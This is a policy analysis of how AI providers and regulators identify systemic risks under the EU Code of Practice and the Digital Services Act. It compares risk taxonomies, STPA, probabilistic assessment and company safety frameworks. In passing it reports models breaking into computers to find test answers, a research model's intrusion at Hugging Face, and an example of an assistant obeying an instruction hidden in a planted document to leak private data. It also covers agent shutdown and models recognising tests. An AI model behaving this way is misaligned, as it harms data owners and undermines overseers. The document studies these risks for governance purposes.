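The EU has already let another group of companies identify their own systemic risks. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks every year. The law lists four areas to cover:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

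Platforms have fewer grounds for excluding a risk than signatories of the Code do. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA doesn't limit systemic risks to the most advanced services or require an effect on the EU market. Platforms must also publish their assessments and undergo independent audits.

Even so, Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that social media companies had mostly kept to the four areas in their first two rounds of reports. A notable exception was Meta, which added a category, "Deceptive and Misleading", for behaviour such as fraud. Very few companies defined systemic risk.

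This alone doesn't prove that the companies searched badly, because the four areas are broad and the companies separated narrower risks within them, such as terrorist content and hate speech. Their accounts of the risks' causes are more revealing. In its 2024 report, X described many of the harms on its service as extensions of offline risks and emphasised misuse by "bad actors". Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility away from the company. Hacker and colleagues cite a later case in which Grok, an AI chatbot integrated into X, produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale. A search focused on outsiders' misuse could easily overlook how a company's own product contributes to harm.

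Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) compared how seven services' reports from late 2024 and from a year later covered risks to elections and public debate. It found little progress. Companies still focused on bad actors and seldom examined whether their own recommendation systems or business incentives caused harm. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, despite Instagram's younger users and its political influencers. LinkedIn considered whether its design might worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk. These are campaigning groups' judgements about one area of risk, though Watolla's criticism of X is consistent with them.

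The companies' ratings are also hard to compare. Google used no severity scale, while Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X five. Facebook put child sexual abuse material at level 5, hate speech at 4 and breaches of intellectual property at 2 before counting its safeguards, and all three at 2 after counting them. Readers cannot tell from these final ratings which risk most needs further work. Cox warned about this loss of detail.

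The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, covered 25 services in its second annual report. The report included risks that companies had not identified if several independent experts from research institutions and civil society had corroborated them. The Board did not assess whether any company had complied with the law, and it declined to name best practices. The Code does not require a comparable public report on the risks of AI models.

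The quality of DSA assessments also matters for the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues point to the Act's recital 118, on models embedded in very large platforms and search engines. It suggests presuming that DSA risk management satisfies the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and "are identified in such models". A company that overlooks such a risk could therefore appear to satisfy both laws.

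The Commission has shown that it will punish a poor assessment. On 28 May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and payments to influencers could spread them. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026).

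An AI provider could make the same mistake by copying risks from a published taxonomy without examining its own model, but the Commission might find that harder to prove. For Temu, the Commission had testers buy phone chargers and baby toys, many of which failed safety tests, and used data from customs authorities. A regulator could similarly test hiring tools with fictitious applicants, but it would struggle to test for concentration of power this way.

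Correcting the assessment has also taken a long time. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan in October 2026, two years after it opened the case. Under the plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the company will analyse the risks specific to its own service and judge its safeguards by "reliable metrics".

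## Where lists of risks fall short for general-purpose models, and the alternatives

A provider that checks its model only against an existing list can miss a serious risk, even if it checks carefully. Lists suit a machine with one job, such as a lift, because engineers know what it will do. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, many of which its developer never considered.

### Nobody can prove that a list is complete

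*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) says that no list can cover all the ways AI could cause harm. Some dangers are entirely unforeseen, and others are "unknown knowns", which people understand in principle but overlook because of how they test. The safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026 are a similar case.

A provider can estimate how many risks it has missed by asking two teams to search separately. Say one team finds 40 risks, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so perhaps it finds about half of all the risks there are. The estimated total is:

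40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Between them the teams found 50 different risks, so about 10 are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently. If both start from the same taxonomy, they will tend to find the same risks and miss the same ones. With 28 risks in common, the estimated total would fall to about 43. The teams would have found 42 of them and would seem almost finished, even if the taxonomy had led both to overlook a whole subject.

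A list of risks can be useful without being complete. Most people working from memory would forget risks that a published list includes, and a provider can add an entry whenever it finds a risk the list missed. These are good reasons to start with a list, but a provider shouldn't stop looking for risks just because it has an entry under every heading.

### One risk under two headings, or under none

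Gipiškis and colleagues pointed out that many taxonomies mix capabilities, events and harms. This becomes a practical problem when a provider divides up the work. For example, fraudsters can use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives and ask for money. The model's ability to deceive is a capability, the fraud is an event, and the lost savings are a harm. A provider that lists all three could have three teams study the same thing.

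Fraudulent calls to a few thousand pensioners could also go unstudied. The calls are probably too simple to count as the "sophisticated" attacks in the Code's definition of cyber offence. Harmful manipulation involves large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the pensioners may be neither. The teams working on cyberattacks and manipulation could each leave the fraud to the other.

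Combining several lists doesn't necessarily help, because their categories differ. Irigoyen and colleagues compare four taxonomies. The MIT taxonomy groups privacy with security, while one from the OECD groups it with human rights and fairness. Steimers and Schneider give privacy its own category. Uuk and colleagues have no privacy category, so a privacy risk would probably go under fundamental rights, and their "security" category covers arms races and geopolitical instability. Merging these lists by category name would therefore combine some very different concerns.

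Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, because real risks are connected and often fit more than one category, however the categories are defined. Overlaps are better than gaps, since a missed risk can leave people unprotected and a duplicate just wastes some time. After the search, the provider can write each risk as a chain from source to event to harm, merge the chains that match, and make one team responsible for each remaining chain. It should do this before counting or ranking the risks.

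### Categories that are too broad or too narrow

"Loss of control" covers a model that copies itself to another company's computers to avoid being switched off. It also covers models that break into another company's computers to look for the answers to a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A test of whether a model can copy itself would provide little evidence about the second danger, but a provider that ran only that test could still report that it had assessed loss of control.

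Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for using such broad categories, which they say make it hard to distinguish levels of concern or notice unexpected risks.

Narrow categories soon create too much work. Pairing each of the Code's 37 sources of risk with each of its five types of risk gives 185 combinations. If each combination took the 20 business days that the Code suggests for a typical evaluation, one team would need 3,700 business days, or about 15 years. Many of the combinations would be pointless, but identifying those would also take time.

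A hierarchy solves much of this problem. The taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues has five levels, from four broad categories down to individual hazards. Assessors stop near the top for a quick assessment and continue further down for a thorough one.

A sensible rule is to split a category when its pathways need different tests or safeguards. Self-copying and breaking into computers to get test answers would then be separate entries, while fake calls from a grandson and from a granddaughter would share one.

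### Risks that combine or spread

Some risks appear only when several sources are present together. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. Together these could allow it to plan an attack that would be impossible if any one were missing. An assessor who considered each source separately might find them all acceptable.

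Checking every combination is not realistic. The Code's 37 sources form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three.

Cascading risks are also difficult to list, because the eventual harm may look nothing like the original fault. Suppose an AI system gives slightly worse diagnoses to one group of patients. The harm grows as more hospitals use the system and as other systems built on similar models repeat the error. Doctors then change how they work because they rely on the system's advice. The result is a public-health problem that no single hospital caused. A list might include both "bias" and "public health" without showing how one can lead to the other.

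The practical reply is to check pairs systematically and larger combinations more selectively. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from threats that people already know about or can imagine. They also provide "propagation operators", which describe how harm can spread or grow. These include accumulation, in which small harms add up, and correlation, in which many systems fail in the same way.

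An assessor can ask whether each of these applies to any given entry on an ordinary list. Asking "What if every hospital used this model?" takes almost no effort and would probably have revealed the problem with the diagnoses. The method still depends on the assessor's imagination, and it can't help with a risk whose starting point is missing from the list.

### Models with no fixed use

The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, call language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model might give a patient a wrong diagnosis and an investor a bad forecast. They also describe these models as experimental, because people had little experience of using them on a large scale. Studying past harms helps less than usual, because the next harm may come from a completely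 new use.

A model's provider often doesn't build the products that use it. A toy company might use a model in a talking bear for toddlers, and the provider may not know the bear exists. The risk depends on what the company tells the model to say, how long children play with the bear, and whether a parent is in the room.

Zanotti and colleagues suggest dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as experts on natural disasters do. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings nearby, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. The part that matters most differs between AI products. A system that recommends videos is a fairly mild hazard with enormous exposure. A robot in a care home meets few people, but they may be very vulnerable.

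This division is useful because a provider can reduce exposure and vulnerability without knowing exactly what the hazard is. It can keep a model out of sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis and take special care with children and older people. It can also release the model to a limited number of people first, then watch for problems as use grows.

Limited release is probably the best of these measures, since the provider has to notice a harm but doesn't have to predict it. However, a small trial can easily miss rare harms. If a model seriously harms one user in every 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. A release to 100 million users would seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

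Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that some risks may emerge only when a whole society uses a system. A chatbot can't shift public opinion during a trial with a few thousand people. There may also be little time to learn between a small release and a very large one. ChatGPT, for example, reached a million users in five days. A provider also can't enforce limits on a model that people have already downloaded.

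### Whether benchmarks follow the categories

A category is of limited use if nobody tests for the risks in it. Bench-2-CoP (2025), a study that *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* builds on, examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that AI developers often cite to find out which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tested. It used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than in the final Code.

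Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then had three language models label the same questions and measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Language model | Agreement with experts on capabilities | Agreement with experts on propensities |
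|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Gemini did best, so it alone labelled the full set of questions. Its labels were very unevenly distributed:

| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
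| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Even a low rate of labelling errors could distort the very small counts. If Gemini mislabelled one question in 10,000, about 19 questions would be wrong, which is more than the entire CBRN total. But no plausible error rate would remove the contrast between the top and the bottom of the table.

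The study's totals for the four specified risks are less reliable because they depend on how the researchers grouped the labels. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, compared with 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. Almost all the questions counted under manipulation are about bias or invented facts, and a wrong answer in a general-knowledge test counts as an invented fact. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model manipulates, persuades or deceives.

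The totals also count some questions more than once. A question about both bias and invented facts adds two to the manipulation total. A group of 1,353 questions about lawlessness makes up most of the cyber offence figure and also counts towards CBRN risks. Lists of risks have the same double-counting problem.

The zeros mean that a provider couldn't rely on these six well-known benchmarks to assess loss of control. Developers also run specialised tests, often in private, so some may still check whether models can evade oversight.

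Even a benchmark with the right label may be poor evidence. The European Commission (2025) summarised a review of benchmark research that gave nine reasons for caution. Many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to, and some never clearly define what that is. Fairness and bias are especially difficult.

### What an average score can hide

By September 2026, some public benchmarks existed for all four specified risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presents the Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard that compares 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. A higher score means safer behaviour.

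The researchers test each item in several versions. They change the wording, formality or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in a realistic workplace scenario, with documents and pressure to finish a task. They exclude the original from the score because a model may have seen it during training.

Users can view an average across the versions or a worst-case score, which counts only a model's lowest result on each item. All 18 models score about 15 to 37 points lower on the worst-case measure.

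| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen look equally safe on average. But Llama's failures seem to be spread over many more items, so someone looking for a harmful answer would have more places to find one.

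Part of the fall is due to chance. If a model behaved safely on a random 90% of attempts, it would pass all five versions of an item only 59% of the time (0.90⁵), even though no version was harder for it than the others. The worst case is still the better measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. For harms that arise in everyday use, the average is usually more informative.

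Moving from the reworded items to the workplace scenarios also lowered some models' scores and raised others. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69.0 to 51.5, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.0 to 90.7. A provider that tested only short, isolated requests could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about its model.

The manipulation scores need to be interpreted with particular care. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of 96 altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. Some of the low scores may therefore come from items that no longer tested manipulation. The two language models that graded many of the answers also agreed less closely with human graders on manipulation than on the other risks.

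The dashboard can combine a model's safety score, *s*, with a measure of its general capability, *c*, according to how much weight, *w*, the user gives to capability:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

With equal weights, a capable, well-behaved model with *s* = 88 and *c* = 60 and a weaker, badly behaved model with *s* = 50 and *c* = 30 both score about 59. A user couldn't tell from the combined score that the two models would need very different safeguards.

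A model could do well in all four categories, whatever the settings, and still discriminate against job applicants or make lonely users more isolated. The index also doesn't measure how many people use a model. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

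Safety engineers in other industries often begin with a system and ask how it could become dangerous. In aviation, rail and car manufacturing, they use methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as keeping a system within limits. Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, because people and machines may act on wrong information or interfere with each other.

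*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read confidential code and use the internet, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. One small part of the analysis, about switching the agent off, shows how the four steps work.

The first step is to name the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends confidential data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives the safety rule that the agent must not send such data out.

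The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. It includes people and teams as well as software, with arrows for the instructions they give and the information they get back. For example, the team that maintains the safeguards can shut down the agent, so an arrow runs from the team to the agent.

In the third step, the analyst takes each instruction and asks four questions about it:

| Question | Answer for the shutdown |
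|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | The agent keeps running while data leaks out |
| What if someone gives it wrongly? | The team shuts the agent down although nothing has leaked |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off long after the team has dealt with the problem |

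The last step is to explain why each of these might happen. In Mylius's scenario for the delayed shutdown, the company is rushing to finish an important project. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff don't have the authority to overrule the research managers. Decision-makers also underestimate how much harm a leak would do. The company could let security staff stop the agent without asking anyone, and practise this before an emergency.

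An entry such as "loss of control" on a list of risks would probably lead a provider to test the model, but it might not lead anyone to ask who is allowed to switch the model off. Such questions also mattered when OpenAI's tests resumed after the outage in July 2026. An analyst using STPA would treat restarting the tests as an instruction like any other, and would ask what the people giving it needed to know first.

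There is still no good evidence that STPA finds more risks than a list does. Mylius identified causes that an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same kind of agent did not state explicitly, but that outline was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

The most encouraging result comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. If the defects they found had been discovered earlier, at least four major incidents would probably have been avoided. But that judgement was made in hindsight, the trial dealt with a different kind of problem from AI risk, and no second team tried a cheaper method for comparison. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a trial that records the cost and compares the results with those of their current methods.

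STPA also needs a starting list. Mylius's example began with 18 hazards, which were assumed to come from an earlier study of threats. All six losses in the example were losses to the AI company, such as fines or damage to its reputation. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses. A provider looking for systemic risks would have to include them, and could reasonably draw them from the Code's five types of risk.

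The method takes considerable work. Judging by its numbering, the example has at least 24 instructions, which means at least 96 questions before anyone starts to explain the answers. According to Mylius, someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. That person would then have to interview the people who know the system well. Much of the diagram can be reused for the next model, which reduces the work.

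STPA requires a provider to draw the system it is analysing, so the provider has to know about that system. A provider can describe its own laboratory in detail, but not a company that uses its model in a talking bear. STPA is therefore most promising for dangers that arise during development or internal use, and much less helpful for products that other companies build. It also doesn't estimate how likely any danger is.

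### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out which series of failures could damage a reactor's core, and how likely each is. They can often estimate these likelihoods by combining known failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. An AI model has no comparable parts, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method to allow for this.

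In this approach, assessors examine four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. They use several techniques to look for dangers in each. In "bottleneck analysis", they imagine that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible.

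They also consider harm from competence, such as a model giving a criminal excellent help, and harm from incompetence, such as a model misreading a medical scan. The combination can be worse than either, because a system that is very good at planning but bad at foreseeing side effects might carry out an unsafe plan effectively.

The assessors then describe each danger as a chain of events, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, someone plants a misleading document among the files that an AI assistant can search. The assistant finds the document, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider.

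To estimate the probability of the whole chain, the assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps. With invented figures, there might be a 10% chance that someone plants such a document this year, a 20% chance that the assistant then follows it, and a 5% chance that the leak does serious harm:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Small errors compound. If each figure were three times too low, the true probability would be 27 times higher, or about 1 in 37. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose one of nine broad likelihood bands instead of giving an exact number. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe.

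A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table is a risk matrix, so it has some of the problems that Cox described, although its 54 cells make it finer than most. The method's main advantage is that assessors must write down their evidence and assumptions for every chain, so an outsider who disagrees with the result can see which step to challenge.

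The final report gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. But a group with one serious scenario looks the same as a group with twenty unless the reader checks the counts in a separate table. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, they keep the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against complacency, but a team of ten tends to report higher risks than a team of three.

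This method also relies on lists. Its taxonomy includes example hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to look for more in sources such as the AI Risk Repository and specialist catalogues of cyberattacks. They also expect assessors to add hazards specific to the system. If assessors don't, the results will have many of the same gaps as the lists.

The effort required depends on how thorough the assessment is. The simplest version covers only broad groups of features, while the most detailed one examines individual features, how they interact and how harm could spread. Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend using a team, which adds to the work. Experts who reviewed the method liked its chains of events and its records of uncertainty, but asked for exercises to help assessors make consistent estimates. The accompanying workbook was an early version, still in its first user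 tests. As with STPA, nobody had measured whether the method found risks that a simpler search would miss.

### Open-ended testing

A more direct way to find an unlisted risk is to let people explore the model without a fixed set of questions. The Code requires this only after a provider has identified its risks, but a provider could also do some of this exploration before it settles its list. The provider might give nurses, teachers and programmers the model with all its usual tools, ask them to use it for real work, and have them record anything that surprises them. Someone would then consider what harm each surprise could lead to.

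Testers should look at what a model does as well as how well it scores. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, records of the agents' activity showed that they were cooperating, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

The main weakness of such testing is that finding nothing proves very little. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They also warn that more capable models may recognise a test and adapt to it. Because testers follow their own interests, they may examine some dangers many times and others not at all.

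A simple calculation can help the provider decide when to stop. If testers have recorded 200 surprises, and 30 kinds of surprise have appeared only once, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly:

30 ÷ 200 = 15%

Testing is worth continuing at 15%. At 1%, the same testers would probably find little more by doing the same kind of work, but there could still be much left to find. A nurse might notice in an afternoon something that programmers had missed for a month.

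At this stage, a list helps testers see which subjects none of them has tried, and it can help them recognise a harm they might otherwise dismiss as an odd answer. Testing mostly takes skilled people's time, especially for reading long records of what agents have done. The provider must also give outsiders access to an unreleased model early enough for their findings to change the list.

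## How developers and the AI Office have applied the process, 2025 to 2026

None of the safety frameworks compared below names a systemic risk beyond the Code's four compulsory ones. Some companies have more than one framework.

### The published lists

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies as of November 2025. The Institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

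OpenAI and Anthropic have published newer documents since then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own priorities, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in the EU and California. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and this version has been in force since July. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the frameworks in the Institute's comparison.

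| Framework | Risks pursued | Risks deferred or left out, and reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and others need more research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The Code's four specified risks | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting; work on manipulation is "exploratory" |
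| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Concerns below the most severe level belong in other policies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (exploratory) | "Early research" judged the chosen areas likeliest to lead to severe harm |
| Meta, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | A risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable |
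| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | No formal selection process |

The developers' risk lists all include chemical and biological weapons. Harmful manipulation appears by name only on Google DeepMind's list and on the one OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators. None of the lists includes discrimination, privacy, mental health or the environment.

Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the Code's procedure does not bind it, though the AI Act still does.

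### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has the most explicit selection rule. A capability counts as a risk to track only if it meets all five criteria, as The Decoder reports:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
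- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how each harm could occur. Areas that OpenAI understands poorly or cannot yet test well go into a second group, the research categories. These include a model's ability to copy itself, deliberately underperform in tests, and get around safeguards.

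The criteria are much stricter than the Code's. The table gives a rough assessment of three candidates, using OpenAI's criteria.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Discrimination through hiring tools | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, with biology tests | Yes, with matched CVs | Hardly |
| Severe | Yes | Probably not at this threshold | Possibly |
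| Net new | Yes, if AI replaces scarce expertise | Disputed | Possibly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Slow, and only partly reparable | Perhaps irremediable |

Discrimination would almost certainly fail on severity, even if a provider could measure it well. Concentration of power would fail on measurability, because nobody knows how to test a model for it. Neither result is a sufficient reason to reject a risk under the Code. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and its drafters removed measurability from their considerations in March 2025.

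OpenAI's research categories partly make up for the measurability criterion, since the company continues to work on areas it cannot yet test well, but its firm commitments apply to the tracked categories.

According to Fortune (2025), some specialists praised the April 2025 changes for their clearer categories and greater emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, including persuasion, which an earlier version of the framework had tracked.

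### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework. When it published the second framework on 28 May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The second framework has a much lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would easily meet it but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

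OpenAI identifies systemic risks through a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. The risks identified in its framework are exactly the four specified risks. The framework doesn't list any other candidates or explain why OpenAI rejected them, so a reader cannot tell whether the company considered public mental health and rejected it or never considered it.

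OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation, one of the compulsory risks, highlights influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Commercial manipulation, such as pressing customers to overspend, fits this definition less easily than the Code's.

OpenAI's published framework describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. The highest cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. The published document is only a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may be fuller.

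OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts and targeting as well as on the model's text. But a provider must judge whether a risk is acceptable before it releases the model, and monitoring cannot supply evidence that early. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation by November 2025, which shows that a provider can set a threshold for this risk, even if it is imperfect.

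The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It also applies "in some cases" to models used internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That wording matters because a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Meta's method of working back from a catastrophe

Meta begins with outcomes instead of capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta first defines the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then maps the causal pathways that could produce each one and looks for threat scenarios that might be enough to bring it about. Finally, it tests whether its model has the capabilities a scenario needs and could "uniquely enable" that scenario.

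For example, the outcome might be the collapse of a country's payment system. One pathway to it is an attack on a flaw in software that many banks share. In one scenario on that pathway, a small criminal group uses a model to find the flaw and write the attack. Meta would ask whether the model could do this work and whether the group could have succeeded without it.

Each of Meta's entries describes a path from a model to a harm, so unlike many taxonomies, the method doesn't mix capabilities with harms. Meta also holds workshops with outside experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs new assessments if they find any.

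The method is weakest at its first step, because the later steps can't find an outcome that nobody thought of. An outcome must also be catastrophic from the start, so the method is likely to miss harms that build up across millions of small decisions.

The word "uniquely" could also exclude too much. Suppose five companies have models that can all help with the same attack. If each company compares its model with the other four, each can conclude that its own makes no difference, even though the attack would be impossible if none of these models existed. Each company should compare its model with a world that has no such models. OpenAI does something like this in its CBRN tiers, where it measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

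xAI's approach to chemical and biological weapons is more limited. With outside experts, it identified five critical steps in making such weapons and restricts the detailed help its models give with them. According to the Institute, it did not combine the steps into specific scenarios, which the Code requires for every identified risk.

### Three lists from Anthropic

Anthropic names different risks in documents with different purposes. It has a voluntary policy, a compliance framework for California's SB 53 (published in December 2025), and a legislative proposal in which it names the risks it thinks the law should prioritize.

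| Document | Risks named |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Compliance framework for California | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control |
| Proposal for legislation | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that could speed up the other three |

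Much of the difference comes from definitions. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It handles legal definitions with lower thresholds in separate documents. A large cyberattack could meet California's threshold but fall well below Anthropic's.

Harmful manipulation is missing from all three lists. In the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic said it had consulted experts and concluded that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Anthropic has signed the Code, which requires signatories to cover harmful manipulation, so it can no longer leave the risk out for this reason in the EU.

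The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to document its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, was the first. It gives unusually specific reasons for choosing sabotage, in which an AI model inside a powerful organisation tampers with its systems or decisions:

- The possible impact is close to that of the worst risks, because sabotage could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more.
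- The threat is plausible once models are about as capable as Anthropic's human research scientists, since people would probably let them work with little oversight.
- Early work on sabotage gives the company practice for later problems.

If the chance of a catastrophe were 2%, an increase by half would make it 3%, and the expected harm would also rise by half. This is why Anthropic ranks sabotage near the top even though the sabotage itself might hurt nobody. Unlike most other published reasons for selecting a risk, this simple calculation lets a reader dispute a particular number or assumption.

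In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report still left cyberattacks out of its core threats. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic argues that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion.

Leaving cyberattacks off the list is consistent with Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic", but that definition may be too narrow for its purpose. Attackers could use hacking to steal a model or disable its safeguards, which would make the other threats on the list worse. Anthropic itself argued that sabotage belonged on the list because of what it could lead to, and the same reasoning could apply to cyberattacks.

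Outsiders also have to keep up with frequent changes. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the current version. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### No published fifth risk

None of the compared frameworks presents a provider-identified systemic risk in the Code's sense. Automated AI research comes closest. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. The Code treats this ability as a source of risk rather than a systemic risk in itself, and its description of loss of control covers much of the danger.

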